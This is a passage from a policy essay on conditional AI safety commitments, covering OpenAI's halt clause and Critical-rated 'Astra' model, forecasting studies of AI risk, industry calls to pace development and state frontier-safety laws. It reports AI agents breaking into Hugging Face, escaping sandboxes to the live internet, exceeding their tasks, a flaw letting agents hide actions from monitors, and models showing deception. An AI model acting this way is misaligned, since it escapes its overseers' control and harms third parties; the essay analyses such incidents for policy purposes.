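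All of this is small compared with the years of delay that Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old terms could have required. OpenAI's conduct in August shows that it would accept a delay of several weeks and a permanent increase in running costs. It doesn't show what the company would do if adequate safeguards took two years to build.

### Which event caused the delay

The breach at Hugging Face and the finding about Astra came within weeks of each other, and OpenAI has not explained its response in quite the same way each time. In August it wrote that the two developments together had led it to slow down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Yet on September 1 OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident in order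 to make its training systems more secure. The measures divide roughly as follows:

| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face |
| Paused some RL training for two weeks | Hugging Face, by the September account; both events, by the August account |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements | The threshold |
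| Extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools | The threshold |
| Held back its largest RL run | Unclear, probably both |
| Restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions at release | The threshold |
| Decided to revise the framework | Both events |

The slowdown began before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Axios reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference in the week of the announcement that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI did not reach its conclusion until that Thursday night. The two-week pause, which drew the most attention, is therefore poor evidence that a conditional commitment can stop a company from training. The commitment's effects are easier to see in the restrictions on Astra itself.

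The breach probably also made the commitment easier to keep. After its own agents had broken into another company, OpenAI had strong reasons to want tighter security whether or not it had promised any, since another breach could bring lawsuits and public anger. In the signing model, this means that the benefit OpenAI saw in complying, b, had risen. A developer that reached the same threshold without a breach might have found the same safeguards much harder to accept.

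The breach also exposed a gap in the conditions. It happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, so the halt clause did not apply. At the High level, the framework required safeguards against a misaligned model only when OpenAI deployed it internally on a large scale. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The production safeguards were off by design during the test that led to the breach. This is hard to avoid, because measuring the most a model can do requires testing a version that rarely refuses. Testing for the trigger can therefore be dangerous, and a commitment that adds protection only after the trigger fires does not cover that danger.

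### Whether OpenAI halted

On a favourable view, the commitment worked. OpenAI delayed work and published the rating when it could not rule out the capability, even though a negative finding would have spared it the expense. Fortune describes the delay as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety.

OpenAI also reported evidence that its safeguards had improved. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden cybersecurity requests that used jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. Another test imitated the Hugging Face breach by giving models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. The 2023 rule would have needed this kind of evidence, which goes beyond specifying safeguards.

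They are also OpenAI's own results. Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the jailbreak requests, which leaves the other layers of protection to catch them. A model that behaves well in a test built around a known incident could also misbehave in a situation that nobody thought to include. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems they had found in a pilot review earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Monitoring was one of the main protections that OpenAI relied on, though it is unclear whether the monitoring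 flaw was open while the company was developing Astra.

The less favourable view is that OpenAI never halted. The clause covers further development of the model, and work on Astra that met the new requirements continued throughout August. The large run that OpenAI restarted on August 28 was for future versions of Astra, which would presumably be at least as capable. Four days later, the company announced that Astra was Critical. It did not at any point declare the trigger met and stop all development of the model.

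A defender could say that OpenAI applied the halt to one workload at a time. Work continued where OpenAI had settled the security requirements and the workload met them, and stopped where the requirements were still unsettled, as with the largest run. That is a sensible way to manage risk, and it may have protected the public about as well as a complete stop. But few people who read "halt further development" in 2025 would have expected some of the work to continue.

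The condition for ending the halt makes the question almost impossible for outsiders to settle. OpenAI could argue that the required halt ended as soon as it began, on either of two possible trigger dates. If the trigger fired on August 7, the company can say that the stricter controls it described that day already specified its safeguards. If it fired on September 1, when the company confirmed the rating, those controls were already in use. The August 7 argument is rather weak, because OpenAI was still setting higher requirements for its largest runs after that date. But the company had published no Critical standard that anyone could use to check whether the specification was complete.

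Some vagueness in the promise may have helped. In an invented example, a developer loses 200 from a full halt and 60 from a partial pause, which delivers only 40 percent of the benefit. The penalty for reneging is 30, as before. A reluctant developer values the benefit of a full halt at 100. If the promise clearly requires a full halt, complying leaves the developer 100 worse off, which exceeds the penalty, so it reneges and the public gets nothing. If a partial pause will pass as compliance, the net loss is 60 − 40, or 20, which is less than the penalty, so the developer goes through with it.

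A more committed developer sees a benefit of 200 in a full halt and would break even on it, so it would keep a strict promise. Under a vague promise, it prefers the partial pause, which leaves it 20 better off but gives the public less than half the protection of a full halt. Vague terms therefore secure a partial pause from developers that would have broken a strict promise, but they also let developers that would have kept one avoid a full halt. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of developer OpenAI was in August, because both would have chosen the partial pause.

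On the published evidence, OpenAI made a serious attempt to meet its duty to protect Astra during development, but it did not carry out the promised halt in the ordinary sense of the word. The commitment therefore held for someone who supported the framework because it promised better safeguards, but was only loosely kept for a pessimist who wanted the stop it promised.

### Restraint that no threshold required

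OpenAI's next pause was shorter but broader. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that the pause followed reports of agents going beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites. No threshold in the Preparedness Framework called for this pause, but it came closer to a halt than anything OpenAI had done in August under a clause that used the word "halt".

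During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI added that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days. The experiments tested whether the defences worked, which the halt clause does not require. OpenAI found these flaws only weeks after it had put its new security requirements in place and restarted its largest run.

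The public learned on October 23 that training had been running again for three weeks. In the September pause, as in the August one, nobody outside the company had a formal part in deciding that the repairs were good enough.

OpenAI also held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model so far and praised it for staying within its authorised scope. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

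In both cases OpenAI responded to how a model had behaved, whereas the Critical threshold depends on what a model is able to do. Bad behaviour is in some ways easier to act on. Staff who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can agree that an agent should not have been on the internet, and they don't have to estimate how many attackers would use a capability. But behaviour gives a later warning, because a model has to misbehave where somebody can see it, and a sufficiently dangerous model might do irreparable harm the first time.

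The September pause can be used to argue both for and against relying on voluntary promises. An optimist can argue that OpenAI stopped voluntarily and so doesn't need a binding rule. A critic can answer that OpenAI stopped after its models had escaped, that it chose how long to stop, and that a company under more financial pressure might not stop at all. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

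OpenAI has rated a second model Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on November 5 the company began offering GPT-6 Cyber, a model that specialises in finding and attacking software flaws, to a few vetted customers, and planned to extend access over the following weeks. If OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards for cybersecurity by then, the halt clause no longer applied. The clause can stop work in each area only until the company writes a standard for that area, even if it later rates more models Critical.

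OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by the end of November, more than three months after announcing it. According to its November 18 post, a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company also now prepares safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The reviews require more than a specification, but the post says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

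At the end of November, OpenAI also proposed industry-wide standards under which progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This condition is stricter than the one in OpenAI's own halt clause, but the company did not promise to meet it unilaterally.

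## Whether optimists and pessimists agree once the evidence arrives

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each declared one of their highest thresholds met. A developer that declares this has decided that the trigger has fired, but people who have argued about AI risk for years may still disagree about what should follow. How far the evidence brings them together depends on whether they disagreed only about how likely the trigger was to fire, or also about what would be at stake if it did.

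Public debate tends to blur these two disagreements. Forecasting studies separate them better, because the participants have to put a number on each.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find out why (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*). The "sceptical" group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The "concerned" group had 11 domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

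The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. The median answers to this and some related questions were:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
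| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The discussion barely narrowed the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining disagreement.

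The two groups almost agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The sceptics were, if anything, slightly more confident that it would, so they were not optimists about that trigger in the sense used here. Dividing each group's final forecast of catastrophe by its forecast of powerful AI roughly estimates the chance of catastrophe it expects if such AI arrives, which is about 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the concerned group. The division is crude because it combines medians from separate questions and assumes that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe. Still, the second figure is about 170 times the first, so most of this disagreement was probably about how dangerous powerful AI would be if it arrived.

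In their thousand-year forecasts, however, the two groups gave almost the same probability to very bad outcomes, which included large falls in population or human wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics mostly doubted that the danger would come soon after the capability arrived. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. If a commitment's trigger were AI that outperforms people at most work, both groups might agree that it had fired, but the sceptics might still think they had centuries to respond.

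### The findings that would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that will mostly be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding is very close to a trigger. The sceptics gave little weight to theory but said they would respond to a real demonstration, while the concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

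Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. The shift can be larger if the rarer answer comes up. To explain their scale, they described a sceptic who gives the catastrophe a 1 percent chance and a particular warning sign a 20 percent chance. If the warning sign appears, the sceptic's estimate of the catastrophe rises to 3.4 percent, and if it does not, the estimate falls to 0.4 percent. Even after more than tripling, the sceptic's estimate would still be far below that of a concerned participant at 25 percent.

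Rosenberg and colleagues point out that probably no question could close most of the gap, because people who knew of one would already disagree less. The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, whereas the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. A developer could therefore publish a test result that one group found decisive and the other found irrelevant.

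The two groups could still agree on a response. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of most of humanity dying. Suppose, in the units of the signing model, that the catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000,000 and that a safeguard with a compliance cost of 100 removes a tenth of the risk. The safeguard is worth 20,000 at the concerned group's estimate of 20 percent and 120 at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent, so both groups would adopt it. If the response were a long pause with a compliance cost of 1,000, only the concerned group would adopt it.

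That calculation favours the sceptics by counting all of the harm, which a company probably would not do. The study's organisers picked 22 people because they disagreed, so the gap between a typical developer and a typical regulator may well be smaller. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the results, found the emphasis on extinction misleading because he considers extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

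A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*, but the collaboration's test will come in 2030, when most of its questions resolve. Meanwhile, the institute has studied how experts judge one trigger.

### A capability that arrived early

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause, on purpose or by accident, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then revised the estimate for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities.

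In one scenario, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix failed experiments. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.5 percent in that scenario, compared with 0.3 percent without assuming it. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. But according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

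Many of these experts were therefore optimists who did not expect the trigger to fire soon but saw high stakes if it fired. Conditional commitments are meant for such people. Someone who expected the capability in 2032, and thought it would raise the risk fivefold, has no reason to think it less dangerous because it arrived in 2025. If anything, an early arrival is worse, because there has been less time to prepare.

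They also thought that safeguards would work. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. With two safeguards, that estimate fell to 0.4 percent, which removed nearly nine-tenths of the increase from AI. Under the first, developers would keep their best models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks. Under the second, the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Developers can promise only the first, so an if-then commitment by AI companies could not deliver the full reduction the experts forecast.

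A later survey makes this evidence less encouraging for Karnofsky's idea. The institute questioned another panel in connection with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found that AI did not help novices complete the three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the 77 respondents were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The institute first heard about the trial in August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists. The earlier panel had judged that AI matching the virologists would raise the annual risk to 1.5 percent. Yet before the new panel learned the trial's results, its median estimate of the risk for 2028 was 0.3 percent, the same as the earlier panel's figure without that capability.

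These were different panels, and the second question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Developers had also strengthened their safeguards in the meantime. The comparison cannot show that any individual went back on an earlier view. But it would also fit a familiar pattern, in which people see a test as a sign of danger until a model passes it, and then see it as just a test. If that happened, people's answers about hypothetical stakes poorly predict how they will see those stakes after the trigger fires.

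### How forecasters responded to the trial

Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel again three months later, when the respondents knew the outcome of the trial, and 65 of the 77 answered. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

The range of estimates also became much narrower. In the first survey, the middle half had run from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 200. This narrowing is the best evidence here that a shared result can bring people closer together. It is hard to say how much of it came from the trial, though, because the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and some may have moved towards the group's view.

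People who understood the capability best also disagreed about the danger. Among the 15 respondents who Parry and colleagues found had predicted the trial most accurately, the middle half of estimates for the risk of an outbreak ranged from 0.01 to about 0.7 percent in the first survey. They differed about things a laboratory trial cannot measure, presumably including how many people would attempt an attack.

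The trial was reassuring, so the second survey mainly tests whether people who fear AI will accept good news. Respondents answered only hypothetical questions about bad news. When they were asked to imagine a new trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7 percent, up from 0.3. A result like that would surely count as a trigger under most companies' policies. The increase in estimated risk might be enough to justify better classifiers, but it would not obviously persuade a doubter to accept a pause.

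### What two opposed schools agree on

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and transforms the world within a few years. The same month the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, as electricity did. Members of both groups then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement that Asterisk magazine published that November.

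Narayanan, Kapoor and Kokotajlo defined "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do nearly everything humans can do, only faster and more cheaply. If a company develops and deploys such a system within a decade, even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that things "would not be normal at all" and that their own view will have failed. They disagree with Kokotajlo about how likely this trigger is to fire, but agree that it would matter enormously.

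The joint statement has eleven points, several of them about policy. Both sides want developers to disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to check models during and after training. They want governments to hire people who understand the technology and to watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret. They think nobody should let current AI systems control critical infrastructure, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.

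The writers looked for measures that make sense whatever the timeline, and most of their eleven points are things governments and companies can do now. None is a pause or any other response that would begin when strong AGI appears. The agreement is therefore sturdier than a conditional one, because nobody's support depends on the trigger staying unlikely. But it leaves open what the two sides would do if Kokotajlo turned out to be right.

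Optimists and pessimists could watch the same trigger fire and still ask for different responses. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can manage AI largely by controlling it, such as by limiting what it can do and access, even if nobody solves alignment. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, accepts this for weaker systems but expects the controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, which makes alignment essential. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also objects to preparing only for risks that are immediate enough. After a trigger fires, someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would want tighter permissions and monitoring, while someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project might want development to stop until researchers understood the system's goals.

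Optimists and pessimists might not agree that a trigger has fired. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, and do not think anyone can develop it in a laboratory. On that view, a developer's internal tests could never show that it had arrived. Both sides also expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so high scores could not show which side was right. The two sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

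Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in an earlier post, which the joint statement quotes, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI builds better AI. Less than a year after the joint statement, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that this was starting to happen.

### The public positions of 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

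Both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, and Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Sam Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". However, the signers had asked only for the ability to slow development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks so many could sign because a person could support getting ready without believing that the time to act had come or endorsing a particular view of the danger.

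Comments from several signers, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, support his view. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Their agreement resembles that of 2023 but is even less specific, since the letter names neither a trigger nor a response.

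Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, although he did not want them to stop training. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack, after which he feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman agreed publicly the same day and promised to admit evaluators too.

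Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but he seems to have meant something different from Amodei. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Amodei was mainly worried about what happens during development, and withholding a release does not help with that.

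Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026) describes a post in which Mark Zuckerberg rejected calls for an industry slowdown. He argued that each company already has reason to move at a safe speed, since customers will avoid agents that disobey them and the law makes companies liable for harm. He did not claim that AI was harmless, and Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months for safety and security without asking anyone else to wait. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly sees safety as a problem for engineers that doesn't require new regulation or a slowdown.

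Donald Trump called the concerns about AI a hoax, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump doubles down on AI push amid industry-wide slowdown calls*. At the end of September he promised never to "stifle" the technology. He also cited the American lead over China. The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) quotes him on cooperating with Beijing: "Why would I want to do anything?"

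Yet almost all of them accepted outside scrutiny. Zuckerberg called independent evaluators best practice and wanted more of them. On the day Trump made his promise, he announced a voluntary accord with AI companies that included internal and external reviews, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The joint statement had recorded the same agreement the year before. People with very different views of AI will agree to outside scrutiny, which requires little of them and doesn't commit them to act if the findings are bad.

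### Changed beliefs and changed interests

Amodei's change of position is the clearest candidate for a change of belief. In January he published an essay arguing, in Semafor's summary, that powerful AI could be two years away and that democracies must move fast to stay ahead of autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He was therefore already pessimistic about timing, but he says events over the summer persuaded him that investing in safety was no longer enough and that safety work needed more time.

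He also thinks delay has become more valuable. He wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not deceive people or act independently in any coherent way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In the signing model, this evidence about what researchers can do with a delay raises b, the benefit of complying.

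But a company can come to support a general slowdown without changing its beliefs. Suppose slowing down alone would cost a leading developer 100, including 60 in business lost to rivals that carry on. It values the safety benefit at 50, so it refuses. If everyone slows down together, the cost falls to 40 and the developer is in favour. A company that is behind may see the same benefit of 50 but lose 70 in a joint slowdown, because it gives up a chance to catch the leaders. It will publicly oppose the slowdown that the leader supports, even though the two agree completely about the danger.

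The positions taken in September fit this uncomfortably well. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead", which appeals to those who are ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public when he wrote. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to go faster. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach, and a common standard would spread the burden of preventing the next one.

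Interests do not explain every difference. Zhao of Meta signed the July letter and commented in it that leading developers were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Seven weeks later his chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown. The letter did not ask for one, so the two men did not strictly contradict each other, but their shared employer cannot account for the difference in tone. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) reports that Altman told *Fortune* OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because "given everything happening with safety" it would be a bad time. He may have been truly concerned about safety, or he may have judged that investors would be wary.

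The restrictions a company adopts alone are better evidence of its beliefs than those it asks everyone to adopt, because they don't also hold back its rivals. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before anyone else had agreed to them, and later delayed a training run. OpenAI paused more than once. Meta, by its own account, held Muse back for months, so by this measure it does not look much more reckless than the companies that called for a slowdown. The evidence of 2026 seems to have persuaded most of these executives that some delay can be worthwhile, but they still disagree about whether anyone else should have a say in how long it lasts.

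### Triggers that passed without a pause

Some critics argue that AI has already passed several triggers that people would once have taken seriously, so arguing over future ones misses the point. They say a cautious person writing a commitment in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI showed what looked like deception, or pretended to share its developers' values. Models have since done things of this kind, and development has continued. The critics propose "retroactive if-then commitments", under which companies would act as though they had made those promises and pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place. They do not accept borderline results as an excuse, because they think a commitment should apply when a system looks potentially dangerous.

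The argument is right that people adjust to each new capability and then set the next threshold a little higher, which a real commitment is supposed to prevent. But nobody signed the promises of 2020, and anyone who invents them now can pick the milestones knowing which ones AI has reached. The condition for ending the pause is also demanding. If safety researchers must agree with one another, a single persistent disagreement could extend the pause indefinitely.

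The main reply is that people have learned something since. A person in 2020 would have chosen deception as a trigger because it seemed likely to appear only in very dangerous systems. It has since appeared in less dangerous ones, so it turned out to be a poor sign of danger. The virology test may be a similar case, since novices in the laboratory trial gained no clear benefit from models of the same period. Amodei's point about 2023 supports this reply, and some defenders of the original policies agree with him. They think a global pause that year would have prevented useful alignment research while hardly reducing the risk of catastrophe, and that pausing at the point the first RSP implied would have been much better.

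Advocates of an earlier pause can answer that, besides any benefit to the research, it would have taught governments and companies how to pause again, even if it had been brief and little had been at stake. This is plausible, but there is little evidence either way, and an early pause that seemed pointless could have discredited the next one.

Whether a developer may fairly move a threshold depends on what it has learned. If new evidence shows that a capability is less dangerous than people thought, a developer that ignored it would be wasting effort on the wrong risk. If the developer has learned only that the safeguards are expensive, or that its rivals will not wait, the danger has not changed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, for reasons that were mainly about cost and rivals. Those reasons may be sound, but they do not make AI that accelerates its own development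 any less dangerous.

The 2023 defence is also of little help with the triggers of 2026. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. By his own reasoning, gaining time has become worthwhile just as the leading developers have started to meet their highest thresholds.

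## Ways to make the agreement hold

If evidence does not bring optimists and pessimists together, whether the agreement holds depends more on the terms of the commitment. The terms can raise the penalty for reneging, make compliance less burdensome, let someone other than the signer decide whether the trigger has fired, or make the signer pay before it fires. Each change also affects whether an optimist will sign.

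### Penalties and false triggers

In the signing model, the optimist who sees little use in the safeguards (b = 20) reneges because complying would leave it 80 worse off, while the penalty R is only 30. If R rises to 100, it complies. It also still signs, because it gives the trigger a 2 percent chance and its expected gain is

3 − 0.02 × 80 = 1.4.

A strict penalty therefore gives this developer little reason not to sign as long as the trigger seems unlikely. If the forecast were 50 percent, the developer would need a benefit of more than 40 to sign, so binding terms are easiest to agree on while few people expect the trigger to fire.

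This calculation assumes that the trigger fires only when the capability is really there. Suppose there is also a 3 percent chance of a false trigger, which would force the developer to spend 100 on safeguards that bring no benefit. Its expected gain is now

1.4 − 0.03 × 100 = −1.6,

so it refuses to sign. Under the old penalty of 30, false triggers hardly mattered, because the developer would have reneged on them as readily as on real ones.

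The risk of a false trigger can also deter a developer that takes the danger seriously from signing. The optimist with b = 500 would adopt the safeguards without any promise if the capability arrived, so it gains only the 3 in goodwill by signing. A 3 percent chance of a false trigger cancels that gain, and a 4 percent chance makes signing a loss.

Outsiders will therefore find a refusal hard to interpret. A developer with b = 20 that does not fear false triggers, but privately puts the chance of a real trigger at 5.75 percent, would also expect to lose 1.6. A company that rejects binding terms may expect the trigger sooner than it admits, as critics may suspect, or it may distrust the test.

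A more accurate judge or a fast appeal would help. If the chance of a false trigger fell to 1 percent, the developer with b = 20 would gain 0.4 and sign again. If the chance stayed at 3 percent but a review ended every false trigger after the developer had borne a quarter of the loss, the expected loss would be 0.75 and the developer would still gain 0.65.

But optimists and pessimists will want different judges, even if they agree about the stakes. A judge who demands stronger evidence might cut false triggers from 3 percent to 1 percent but miss one real trigger in ten. Suppose two parties both put b at 500, and neither would act without the judge's finding. Each gains 2 from the false triggers avoided. An optimist who puts the chance of a real trigger at 2 percent expects to lose only 0.8 from the missed ones and so prefers this judge, while a pessimist who puts it at 50 percent expects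 to lose 20 and does not. The disagreement about timing that the commitment was supposed to set aside therefore returns when the parties choose a judge.

### Laws that enforce a developer's own framework

California, New York and the European Union have made frontier safety frameworks, which were once voluntary, a legal requirement. The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a set amount of computing. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same duty from January 1, 2027, and the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) repeats much of California's wording.

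The EU's AI Act, by contrast, places binding duties on the providers of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet them. A company can decline to sign the code and show compliance by other means. If it signs, it promises to implement its own framework and report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body.

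| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs |
| What must it do when it changes the framework? | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Record how and why in a changelog, and give the AI Office the full text within five business days |
| What happens if it breaks the framework? | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The Commission can investigate under the AI Act |
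| Must it ever halt? | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so | If it judges a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again |

Neither American law sets a capability at which a company has to stop. Both require the framework to describe thresholds and safeguards, but let the developer choose them. A developer's promise to halt becomes enforceable, but the developer can also delete it and publish the reasons up to 30 days later. In the terms of the model, these laws raise the penalty for reneging, but the only obstacle they add to rewriting the promise is the need to explain the change publicly.

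A fine increases the penalty only slightly. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 covers in full. If the model's compliance cost of 100 stood for $1 billion, one fine would raise R from 30 to 30.1. The reputational damage from losing such a case would probably be much larger, and a company might commit several violations. Still, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

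That uncertainty matters most for vague promises. A company that says it "may consider" a pause can't easily break that promise, so a law that punishes only broken promises gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones. An attorney general who wanted to argue that OpenAI broke its halt clause in August 2026 would have had no published standard for deciding whether the company's safeguards were "specified".

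Making frameworks legally binding may not bind a company to the well-known promises that people argued about, because the company can keep its ambitious goals in one document and its enforceable duties in another. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. This separation is reasonable, since few companies would publish ambitious goals if they could be fined for missing them.

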